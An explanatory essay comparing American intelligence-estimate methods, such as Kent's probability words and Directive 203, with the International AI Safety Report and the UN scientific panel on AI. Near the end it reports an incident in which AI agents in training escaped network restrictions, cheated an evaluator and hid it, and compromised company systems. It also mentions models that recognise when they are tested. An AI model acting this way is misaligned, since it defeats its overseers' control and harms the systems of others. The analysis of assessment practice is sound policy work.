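# Secret intelligence estimates and public international assessments of AI: where the comparison fails

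## What an intelligence estimate is and what a scientific assessment is

An intelligence estimate is a secret judgment on an uncertain matter that a government's agencies agree on and write for its leaders. A scientific assessment is a published review in which experts judge what the available research shows, also for policymakers. The International AI Safety Report and the work of a scientific panel set up by the United Nations are two such assessments of artificial intelligence. The experts who write them have to tell leaders how likely something is when the evidence is thin, how well founded that judgment is, and who among them disagrees.

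American intelligence analysts have rules for all of this, but they developed them while writing for one government, from secret evidence, usually about an opponent who was hiding something. Anyone who wants to borrow the rules for other work needs to know which of them depend on that setting.

### From the request to the reader

The formal American intelligence estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The National Intelligence Council (NIC) is responsible for it. The NIC is a group of senior analysts and outside experts inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to *National Intelligence Estimates*, a guide the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published when Thomas Fingar chaired the NIC, a senior executive official, a senior military official or the chair of a congressional committee can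 request an NIE. The NIC can also start one itself. In either case, the Director of National Intelligence authorises it.

The Congressional Research Service (2008) described the next steps. The Council circulates terms of reference, which define the major issues and assign the drafting. One or more analysts, from ODNI or from an agency, write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies then work through it together. Insiders call this coordination, and it can take a long time. Finally, the heads of the relevant agencies and the Director consider the text.

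General Walter Bedell Smith, then Director of Central Intelligence, started the series of estimates in 1950. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, chaired the board that produced them from 1952 to 1967 and later wrote down its customs. Kent (1994) explains in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* that the estimate belonged to the Director. The agency chiefs could argue with him, but even a clear majority could not outvote him. He could not make them agree either, and a chief who remained unpersuaded put his own view in a footnote. A National Security Council directive of December 1947 had already required national intelligence to carry either the agencies' official concurrence or an agreed statement of "substantial dissent".

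A dissent of this kind comes from a named participating agency and concerns a particular judgment. It can appear in the main text instead of a footnote. *National Intelligence Estimates*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes an estimate in which the agencies stopped "voting" their way to a consensus on the key judgments and set out their differences in the body of the document.

An intelligence estimate has few readers. The 1947 directive named the President, the members of the National Security Council and the agency chiefs, with other departments at the Council's discretion. These readers may ask the question an estimate answers, but they do not help write it. An undated CIA paper on the process counts the exclusion of policymakers from analysis and coordination among its main safeguards. Kent's reason for keeping them out was that analysts who pick a welcome conclusion and reason backwards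 to the facts may get away with it once, but a reader who catches them will stop believing them, and so will everyone he tells. Work sometimes continued after the final text was finished. The contents of the original study, Kent (1975), include post-mortems, which identified deficiencies in the intelligence, and validity studies.

### What the signatories of the Yugoslavia estimate meant

An estimate can go through this whole process properly and still contain a sentence that people interpret differently. In March 1951 the agencies issued NIE 29-51, which assessed the chance that the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its drafters used written contributions from the agencies, about twenty specialists worked hard on the draft, and the agency chiefs reviewed and approved it at a meeting chaired by the Director. Its key judgment was that an attack "should be considered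 a serious possibility".

A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for the CIA's in-house journal. He answered that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, since he and his colleagues had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, the highest was about 80 to 20, and the rest were scattered in between.

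Kent found the disagreement among the authors more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the reader. He wondered whether the board had spent five months seeming to agree on estimates without actually agreeing. The footnote also has a weakness, because an agency can dissent only if it knows that it disagrees. Here, a man who put the odds of an attack at four to one in favor and a man who put them at four to one against could both accept the same two words.

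His remedy was a table. With Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, he first tried to attach odds to eleven expressions, and gave that up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The second attempt had five steps:

- almost certain, 93 percent, give or take about 6
- probable, 75 percent, give or take about 12
- chances about even, 50 percent, give or take about 10
- probably not, 30 percent, give or take about 10
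- almost certainly not, 7 percent, give or take about 5

Kent reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor ruled out and to which analysts could attach no odds. For that reason he wanted no adjective in front of "possibility", least of all "serious".

Some colleagues liked the chart, but many laughed at it. Kent took most seriously the opponents he called the poets, who thought that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision and that readers would ignore them anyway. He conceded the point about readers ("I am not reconciled; I deplore it") and dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary. An undated survey in the CIA's files suggests that he had not exaggerated how differently people interpreted such expressions. "Serious possibility" was among those without consensus, as only 49 percent of analysts and 55 percent of policy officers agreed on its odds to within ten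 points.

### Directive 203

An agreed vocabulary did come, four decades after Kent's article, and it took two disasters. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 that called for regular checks on the quality of analysis. ODNI answered in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203. The present version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments that mostly concern an ombudsman for analysts' complaints, applies to every analytic product of the US agencies. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available intelligence. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, under which analysts should:

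1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including the chance that someone is deceiving them;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their major judgments;
3. keep the underlying intelligence apart from their own assumptions and judgments;
4. assess plausible alternatives;
5. address what matters to the customer, with the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front;
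7. explain how a judgment agrees with or departs from earlier ones;
8. make accurate judgments, without avoiding hard ones for fear of being wrong;
9. use visual material where it helps.

Little in this list requires secrecy, and an author of a public report on AI could already follow nearly all of it. The seventh item, which requires writers to explain changes in their judgments, would suit a field in which last year's judgment is often out of date. The fifth is harder to apply to an international report because the directive is written for one country's officials and refers to implications for "U.S. interests".

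For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same percentages.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

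An analyst who mixes the two sets must note that the terms mean the same thing. On this scale, Kent's own odds for Yugoslavia would have been "likely", while the lowest odds among his colleagues would have fallen on the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Kent and that colleague could not both have signed an estimate that used one of these terms.

The directive separates the likelihood of an event from analysts' confidence in their judgment about it, which depends on the quality of their sources, the soundness of their reasoning and how well they understand the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50 percent with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about a foreign election with two candidates might also give each a 50 percent chance, but with very little confidence. Because readers confuse likelihood with confidence, the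 directive bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence.

The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. A National Intelligence University research paper, which ODNI released in 2024 and which uses information up to April 2019, describes the consequences. Most agencies accepted the three labels but disagreed about what each required. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources; some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the potential for deception. In 2013 a deputy director, Robert Cardillo, directed that the most senior products state likelihood and confidence separately, and the 2015 text adopted this. Confusion persisted, and agencies were still issuing new or revised guidance in December 2018.

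The paper suggests that better definitions alone probably would not solve this problem. In its example, two analysts report that the fictional state of Sylvania is about to invade its neighbour Freedonia. One thinks an invasion is probable and has moderate confidence, which makes sense. The other thinks it is almost certain but has low confidence, which does not make sense, because an extreme probability already requires strong evidence. Likelihood and confidence are distinct, but they depend on the same facts, and a reader given both may not know how to combine them. The paper leaves open whether the agencies should clarify confidence levels, rebuild them, replace them or leave them alone. Anyone who borrows from Directive 203 therefore gets a finished scale for likelihood and an unfinished one for confidence. For AI, the confidence scale may matter more, since so many disputes are about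 how much a given piece of evidence is worth.

Evidence that the standards work is also limited. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman reported what they believed to be the first empirical tests. In two controlled experiments, evaluators used the directive's criteria to grade reports on invented reasoning problems, and the researchers compared their grades with experts'. The evaluators' grades had at least fair statistical reliability, and even novices' grades correlated at least moderately with the experts'. A little training improved both results, though the method of adding up the scores made a large difference. The study did not examine whether reports with good grades are right more often, which matters most to anyone who wants to borrow the standards.

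In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage of them used the seven-step yardstick, and that people just wrote "likely" or "unlikely". The article proposes cutting the seven steps to four, returning to something like Kent's second table. This is one person's recollection in an opinion piece, but it fits with Kent's experience of colleagues who admired his chart and kept writing as before.

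### How a scientific assessment comes about

A scientific assessment goes through stages similar to those of an intelligence estimate, but with different people at each. Many governments usually request it together. All 193 member states of the United Nations, for example, established its AI panel by resolution, according to *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026). Researchers from different disciplines and regions write the assessment, 40 of them for the UN panel, and they draw mostly on published research that any reader can look up. The panel released its first assessment to everyone at once on July 1, 2026.

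Approval procedures vary most from body to body. Governments may have no say over the wording, or they may have to agree to it, as with the UN's climate panel, which works by consensus. The AI panel's designers had to choose an approval procedure, and one proposal resembled the American footnote.

Morse, Trager and Lall wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) for the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative while the UN was still negotiating the panel's form. They wanted a committee of 15 to 20 experts, without direct ties to government or industry, to draft an annual report covering every credible position on each issue. The draft would then go to a council of 40 member states. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds vote. Two-thirds could also adopt the report if consensus failed.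 Advisory councils from industry and civil society could add footnotes if their members were unanimous. These rules were meant to make the process fast, because they thought an annual report could not wait for the kind of consensus the climate panel relies on.

Morse et al. cite no intelligence practice. They compare the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to paragraphs of a treaty, and they take the two-thirds rule from the UN General Assembly and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty comparison is more accurate than one with intelligence estimates because of who dissents. In an NIE, the dissenting agencies are among the authors, and policymakers stay outside the process. In the Oxford design, the dissenters are governments, which did not write the draft and will have to live with its political effects. A state's footnote may therefore record a scientific doubt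 or a political inconvenience, and readers cannot easily tell which. The council could also overrule the experts by a large enough vote, whereas agency chiefs could never overrule the Director. The rule that the committee must include all credible positions is closer to dissent in an NIE, except that it does not require naming who holds each position.

A brief search found no explicit proposal to apply intelligence standards to public assessments of AI. The closest match, a 2024 Belfer Center paper, applies Directive 203 to the AI tools that intelligence analysts use. It concerns the quality of secret analysis and has little to do with international reports.

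### Readers, evidence and the kind of question

Lessons from intelligence estimates may not apply to scientific assessments because of three differences. An estimate is written for one government, while a scientific assessment is written for many, with rival interests in its conclusions. This affects how dissent works, because an agency that disagrees with its colleagues still works for the same president. It also affects vocabulary. Kent could not get a few dozen officials in one city to agree on what "serious possibility" meant, and an international report needs shared meanings across languages.

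An intelligence estimate draws on secret evidence, while a scientific assessment draws on open evidence. Kent once pictured an estimate as a pyramid. The base is fact, much of it from the agencies' own collection, and analysts know more about it than their readers do. Higher up, the analysts only reason from those facts, which any educated reader can do as well as they can. A scientific assessment has no secret base, so readers can check all of it. This makes errors easier to catch and confidence easier to justify, but it also means that no claim can rest on the writers' word alone. Intelligence shared among allies, in NATO or in the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), falls between the two. It is secret but has several governments as readers, so it may be a closer precedent for an international assessment than a national estimate is.

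The last difference is why the answer is missing. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who chaired the National Intelligence Council in the 1990s, distinguished secrets, which are hidden facts that a spy or satellite might uncover, from mysteries, which are questions that nobody can yet answer. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the same council two decades later, drew a similar line between puzzles, which more information can solve, and mysteries, which it cannot.

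Kent had the same idea in 1964 but did not use the names. He imagined an officer briefing his superiors on a photograph of a new airfield. The officer can state as fact that the runway is 10,000 feet long. He can judge, with about 90 percent confidence, that the airfield is military, and other people know for certain whether he is right. But "no man alive can know" whether the foreign government will lengthen the runway, because that government may not have decided. Kent admitted that the Yugoslavia estimate might have belonged to either of the last two kinds, because Moscow might have been concealing a plan or might not yet have had one.

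Secrets call for different remedies than questions no one can answer yet. In September 1962 Kent's office judged in an estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. Donald Steury, who edited Kent's essays, relates that the Director, John McCone, ignored his analysts and pressed for reconnaissance flights, which found the missiles. The flights could settle the question because the missiles were already there, but no flight could have shown whether Stalin would decide to invade Yugoslavia. Much of what governments ask about AI is closer to the question about Stalin. For example, not even developers know what frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) will be able to do in three years. But developers do know things they have not published, so AI has secrets too.

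Intelligence analysts were uncomfortable with mysteries. Kent complained that convention kept them from writing that something was impossible to estimate, because a customer would ask what they were paid for or threaten to consult someone less qualified. When a whole subject could not be estimated, his office issued "intelligence assumptions for planning" instead of an "estimate" and gave ranges rather than single figures. It once had to produce tables of how a foreign power might divide a future stock of fissionable material among weapons that did not yet exist. The office printed a warning across the tables in red in case anyone separated them from the caveats.

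## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Two bodies now write public assessments of AI for governments around the world. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. An interim version came out in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on a single incident that September.

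Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He can settle the Safety Report's wording himself, but on the UN panel he is one of 40 authors who have to agree.

### A chair with the last word

The British government asked Bengio to chair the Safety Report and published the rules for it in February 2024, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The chair appoints the writers and has final authority over the scope and content, "including wording in the final version". Governments nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair and a secretariat try to bring the nominees to a consensus, and the chair decides if they fail. The nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their views noted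 in a footnote or an appendix.

This resembles the practice Sherman Kent described at the CIA, where the Director had the last word and agency chiefs who disagreed wrote footnotes. Bengio's role is therefore closer to that of an estimate's editor than to that of the UN's climate panel, where governments negotiate and approve the summary line by line. The British procedures do not refer to intelligence practice, and a government working quickly could easily have arrived at the same arrangement without it.

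The Safety Report differs, however, in who may write the footnotes. American practice kept policymakers out of drafting intelligence estimates, whereas the Safety Report's panel includes some of them, because many nominees work for the governments that will read it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, lists a panel that included Canada's Chief Science Advisor, an official from France's National Coordination for AI and a legal expert who worked for an Italian undersecretary, as well as academics such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The panel for the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), also had an interim member from Kenya's communications ministry. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) limited such members to "technical feedback only" and gave the writing team full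 discretion over the content.

An estimate told the President what the Director of Central Intelligence thought, but a minister who reads in the Safety Report that something is likely cannot attribute that judgment to any particular person. Bengio, the chair, has "ultimate responsibility" for the 2026 edition, but according to its disclaimer it does not necessarily represent his views, or those of any writer, adviser or supporting government.

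At least one objection by a nominee changed the text before publication. Ciarán Seoighe, deputy head of the funding agency Research Ireland and his country's nominee, said in an interview for Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025) that Ireland had objected to early drafts because they neglected AI's effect on individual human rights, and that the team dealt with this in later versions. This is probably better for readers than a footnote, though without the interview outsiders would not know about the dispute. Seoighe also described a dispute that no redrafting could settle, in which some of the experts thought humans might lose control of AI fairly soon and others thought it could be decades away.

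The procedures call for the writers to acknowledge where and why experts in the wider community disagree, and the 2026 edition does this. On jobs, for example, it describes both economists who expect new work to offset job losses and those who expect automation to cut employment and wages significantly. The summary does not give the number of economists in each camp. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the contributors "differ on some points", but do not identify the points or the people.

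### Thirty countries, then twenty-nine

In January 2025 the panel's nominees came from 30 countries, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations. According to a list of panel members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the countries were those that Britain had invited to Bletchley Park. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim update published in October 2025, still gave the number as 30. The February 2026 edition names 29 countries and the same three organisations, so its reference to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations" is true only because it includes the organisations.

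The missing country is the United States, which had taken part in the Bletchley summit. Its name must have come off between October 2025 and February 2026. Bengio and colleagues give no reason, even where they explain what has changed since the first edition.

When Australia had no nominee in July 2025, the British government kept the country on the list and marked it "awaiting nomination". The United States disappeared from the list altogether, which looks more like a decision than a delay. The list doesn't show whether the American government objected to a finding, to the report's focus on risk, or to taking part at all. An agency that disagrees with a National Intelligence Estimate has to attach its objection to a particular judgment, so the President knows what the disagreement is about. A government can express disapproval of an international report by leaving it, without saying what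 it objects to.

The Safety Report lost the backing of the US government, which could have vouched for the result to its own officials, but it still drew on American expertise. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Princeton helped to write the 2026 edition or advised on it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts.

### "Plausible" and "likely" in the 2026 edition

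The executive summary of the 2026 edition uses many words for uncertainty, including "could", "may", "likely", "plausible" and "uncertain". The introductory chapters explain the scope, the review process and the team's independence, but they do not tie any of these words to a range of percentages. Directive 203 requires American analysts to tie their terms to such ranges.

In the summary's main forecast, Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 it is plausible that progress will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Those outcomes cover nearly everything that could happen, and "plausible", like Kent's "possible", gives no odds. That may well be the honest answer, since nobody knows how fast AI will improve. But they do lean one way, describing current trends as consistent with continued improvement and reporting that most experts expect it.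 A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for rapid progress would want to know how strongly they lean that way.

To be more specific in this edition, the team worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, and with the OECD, which supplied four scenarios ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. The forecasts come closest to what Kent wanted because, unlike the scenarios, they have probabilities. They are the forecasters' judgments rather than those of the chair or the writers, so the team can publish a number without having to agree on one itself.

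The International AI Safety Report does better at conveying how good the evidence is. It states that there is now robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity, while the evidence for risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. It also states that it is still difficult to tell how far practical obstacles hold back people who want to use AI to make biological weapons. Each section lists gaps in the evidence and what has changed since the last edition. An American intelligence analyst would have to compress much of this into a confidence label. Since the agencies never settled what those labels require, a sentence describing the evidence may serve readers better.

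The 2026 edition draws on evidence "published before December 2025". The procedures of 2024 allow high-quality work that has not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait, so an AI company's own paper can count but its unpublished test results cannot. Unpublished knowledge may still affect the text indirectly, because the developers that review drafts know things they have not released. A reviewer from such a company can warn the writers about a mistake without explaining how they know. The writers consider such feedback and use it "where appropriate", but readers cannot see which sentences it changed.

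### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report 2026 aims to help policymakers with what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm.

The UN panel uses the same term with a somewhat different emphasis. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that policymakers need evidence to decide, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence exists. This definition mentions only the risk of waiting. At the launch on July 1, 2026, the other co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, said that policy fails when it waits for evidence and also when it acts without it (automatic transcript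 of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*).

The two bodies describe the problem in the same words, which is weaker confirmation than it seems because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio is involved in each, and two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Intelligence analysts take care not to count one source twice when it reaches them by two routes, and a government reading both reports should do the same.

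The Safety Report came out about two months after its cut-off for evidence. If the next edition follows a year later, governments will by then be relying on evidence about 14 months old. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. On that trend, the systems in use by then would handle software tasks roughly 4 to 11 times as long as those the writers had considered. Research on social effects takes longer. Bengio told reporters at the launch that studies of AI and employment take one or two years, while the systems keep improving. He thought governments should choose policies that would work under several scenarios, because no one can say which will happen.

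American estimators would have found much of this familiar. Kent advised them to state the odds in such cases and to admit when they could not. The two scientific bodies describe the dilemma well but rarely follow that advice. Readers who know that the evidence is incomplete still need to know what the experts think is most likely.

Part of the gap comes from limited access rather than time. The UN panel points out that only developers can fully see the systems they have built, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. More research would not close this part of the gap if companies withhold the data.

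### Forty experts in a personal capacity

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel in the autumn of 2025. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The Assembly had founded the panel by a consensus resolution, but the choice of members was a separate decision. No more than two members may share a nationality. Members serve for three years, according to the Reuters article *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* in The Standard, and must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

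Members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The panel includes two Americans (Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer), two Chinese experts (Haitao Song and Jian Wang) and a Russian (Andrei Neznamov), and they wrote one text together. Ressa said at the launch that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions, and that the differences between nations had not been the hardest part. Personal membership also protects the panel from the kind of loss that the Safety Report suffered, because members can stay on even if their governments stop supporting the panel.

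A secretariat coordinated by the UN's technology envoy gives the panel practical help but does not direct its science, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The panel has no counterpart to the council of states that Morse, Trager and Lall proposed, which would have given governments a say at the end of the process. Governments have their say when they appoint the members, at the start.

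Bengio said at the launch that the panel's work would become very politicized if it made policy recommendations. He thought that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, and he mentioned the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries. The UN therefore created a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments receive the panel's annual report and debate what to do. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, is less sure that separation is enough. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he describes a "fragile equilibrium" in which scientists need freedom from politics to be credible, but governments will use only assessments that are attuned to political realities.

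The panel assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI only "in the non-military domain", whereas the typical National Intelligence Estimate dealt with armies and weapons. This limit probably made the panel easier for states to accept, and its members do not have to ask for evidence that no defence ministry would give them. But the panel cannot help governments assess the military effects of AI, which rival governments have most reason to hide. The boundary between military and non-military matters is also hard to draw. In September the panel suggested that the safety of AI may be becoming a matter of collective security, and its brief was about breaking into computer networks, which armed forces also do.

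### Who can ask the panel a question

American officials can request an intelligence estimate and ask again if the answer does not help them. The UN panel's primary audience is 193 governments, none of which can commission a text or return one for more work. The panel must give the Global Dialogue one report a year, and it can give the Assembly up to two updates. It may also write briefs on topics of its choosing. Governments can question its members. Bengio recalled that at a meeting with the General Assembly on June 19, 2026, many states asked about the gap between countries that build advanced AI and countries that cannot. But the states have different interests, and the panel decides which of their questions to pursue.

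This affects what the panel writes. At the launch, a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Ressa answered that the report was relevant to policy without prescribing it, and that this made it usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". A text for all three capitals has to leave out what any of them would take as an instruction. Analysts writing a national estimate do not recommend policy either, but they know which decision their reader faces and can write for it. Directive 203's fifth standard assumes such a reader when it tells analysts to address what matters to the customer.

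### A text that forty people can sign

The panel had little time to agree on its first report. According to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Secretary-General António Guterres told the members at their first meeting in March that they had a few months to set their working methods, choose priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment. Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half.

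Its disclaimer describes the result as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that 40 scientists who have to agree build toward the center, that the most contested findings had demanded the most evidence and negotiation, and that the text was "the minimum we all agree on". She called it the floor of the panel's concern, not the ceiling. These accounts do not quite fit together, because a text that everyone agrees on would hardly need the disclaimer. If members may reject particular points, some points are not part of the minimum, and readers do not know which.

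Even if Ressa is right, a floor is less informative than it sounds. The agreed text could be the same whether most members think a severe loss of control is unlikely and a few think it is probable, or nearly all think it is probable and a few disagree. A government would want to prepare quite differently in the two cases. Readers of the Yugoslavia estimate also could not tell from the agreed wording how opinion was divided.

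Some of the panel's most important statements concern what no one can guarantee. The members write that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. They wrote in September that stopping one incident was no assurance that humans would keep control of more capable systems. These statements are true and worth publishing, but they are also easy for 40 people to accept, since experts who put the danger at 1 percent and at 60 percent can both sign them.

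The executive summary uses "may" just as loosely. AI "may have reduced workloads" for researchers who screen scientific literature, by roughly 60 percent in some settings. Two paragraphs later, the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The first claim is about a measured past effect and the second is a warning about the future, and the members probably did not mean the same odds by both.

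The committee is not responsible for all of this, since the Safety Report also hedges, although its chair can overrule his advisers. But the report also makes some claims that events could prove wrong, such as its unqualified statement that current systems "lack the capabilities" to escape human control permanently. A chair can print such a sentence even if some advisers would prefer a softer one. One example is weak evidence that the difference in procedure matters, but it is what we would expect if it did.

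### The criticism of July 2026

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that readers have to take the panel's independence on trust, though they do not accuse anyone of bias. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

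Their most serious criticism is that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. Its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, and they expected 40 experts from different fields and regions to disagree, but found a single agreed account and a disclaimer. They want the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, what counts as a consensus and what happens to minority views. Where experts differ, they want it to present each position and its basis, and to use calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty.

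The preliminary report supports their main point. It conveys uncertainty in places, and Ressa told reporters that it flags macroeconomics and labor markets as areas where science cannot draw confident conclusions. But the panel has no published rule for recording a dissent, whereas the Safety Report had one before its writers finished a first draft. A passage about young workers shows what an open disagreement might have added. The panel cites a study in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It treats the contrast as evidence that one technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be so, but the studies could also differ in their methods, timing or the jobs they cover. The fourth standard in Directive 203 would have required the panel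 to consider such alternatives, and an economist on the panel who favored one could have endorsed it by name.

Calibrated language would be harder to introduce than Tucker and colleagues suggest. The American agencies needed decades to agree on a scale even for likelihood. Authors who use a scale also have to find out whether they agree, which takes time that the panel did not have before July. It will have more time for its next annual report, which is due before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

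The critique is also strong on the panel's use of developers' evidence. The panel warns that companies mostly design the safety tests for their own systems. Tucker and colleagues argue that its claims about capabilities nevertheless rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, including benchmark scores and the estimated doubling time for agents' tasks, and they ask how the panel corrects for this. The order of the material shows the problem. The chapter on the evidence opens with sharply rising scores on public tests, one of which Ressa used as a headline at the launch. The panel explains only later that models sometimes memorize answers, that scores on many tests are nearly perfect and no longer tell models apart, and that some models may recognize when they are being tested.

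"Close to developers" is a loose category, though. The panel took the scores in its chart from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects this data, not from company announcements. The better remedy is probably to mark the origin of each claim. Intelligence analysts regularly use sources that have an interest in the answer. Directive 203 allows this but requires analysts to describe each source's credibility. An international panel could do the same openly, for example by noting beside a score who ran the test, who paid for it and whether anyone outside the company has repeated it.

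Critics also object that the report names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. Panel members disclose their interests to the UN, and the critics want those declarations made public. They ask why the report gives so much room to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and less to the harms of existing systems. They suspect that the emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members, but nobody can check this without an account of how the panel ranked its topics. They also think the report undersells laws and agreements already in force, such as the EU's AI Act.

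The critics were too suspicious when they called it unclear whether governments filter the panel's findings as they do the climate panel's summaries. The preliminary report states that the panel had full discretion over its content, and Bengio had described the separation from policy at the launch, a week before the critique appeared. In September the panel repeated in a press release that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. These statements don't address the critics' other questions, which concern minority views, calibrated language and how members weigh a developer's evidence.

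### The brief of September 2026

The panel's first brief concerned an incident between May and July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated across test runs meant to be separate. The agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel published its assessment on September 21, about two months later, as an "advance unedited version" that it will replace as corrections come in. It keeps earlier versions available so readers can see what has changed.

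This partly answers the evidence dilemma, because a body that can publish on one event within two months does not have to wait for its next annual report. The evidence is also easier to trace than in July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by both companies, on an investigation by METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, and on wider research. Both companies have an interest in how the story is told, but here readers can compare their accounts with an outside one.

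The panel still does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, adds that the panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Kent would have approved of the panel's refusal to invent a number and its decision to separate what the incident shows from what might happen later. He might have been less happy with the panel's claim, elsewhere in the press release, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Many officials will read only the press release, and they will come away with that strong claim and no probability to weigh it against.

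A second problem is that the two documents define loss of control differently. Under the UN brief's definition, people have lost control once they can no longer count on being able to steer an AI system that acts on its own, limit what it does or shut it down. The Safety Report's definition is much more demanding: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that breaks out of a test for some days before engineers stop it could count as loss of control under the UN definition, but not under the Safety Report's.

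In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In September Bengio said that the three conditions for it had all come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. A minister who read both might conclude that the experts had changed their minds. They may have, since the incident was new evidence and the systems had improved, or the two bodies may have been using "loss of control" to mean different things. Directive 203 requires American analysts to explain when a judgment departs from an earlier one, but neither body has to reconcile its text with the other's, even though Bengio leads both.

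## The climate panel: one text approved by many governments

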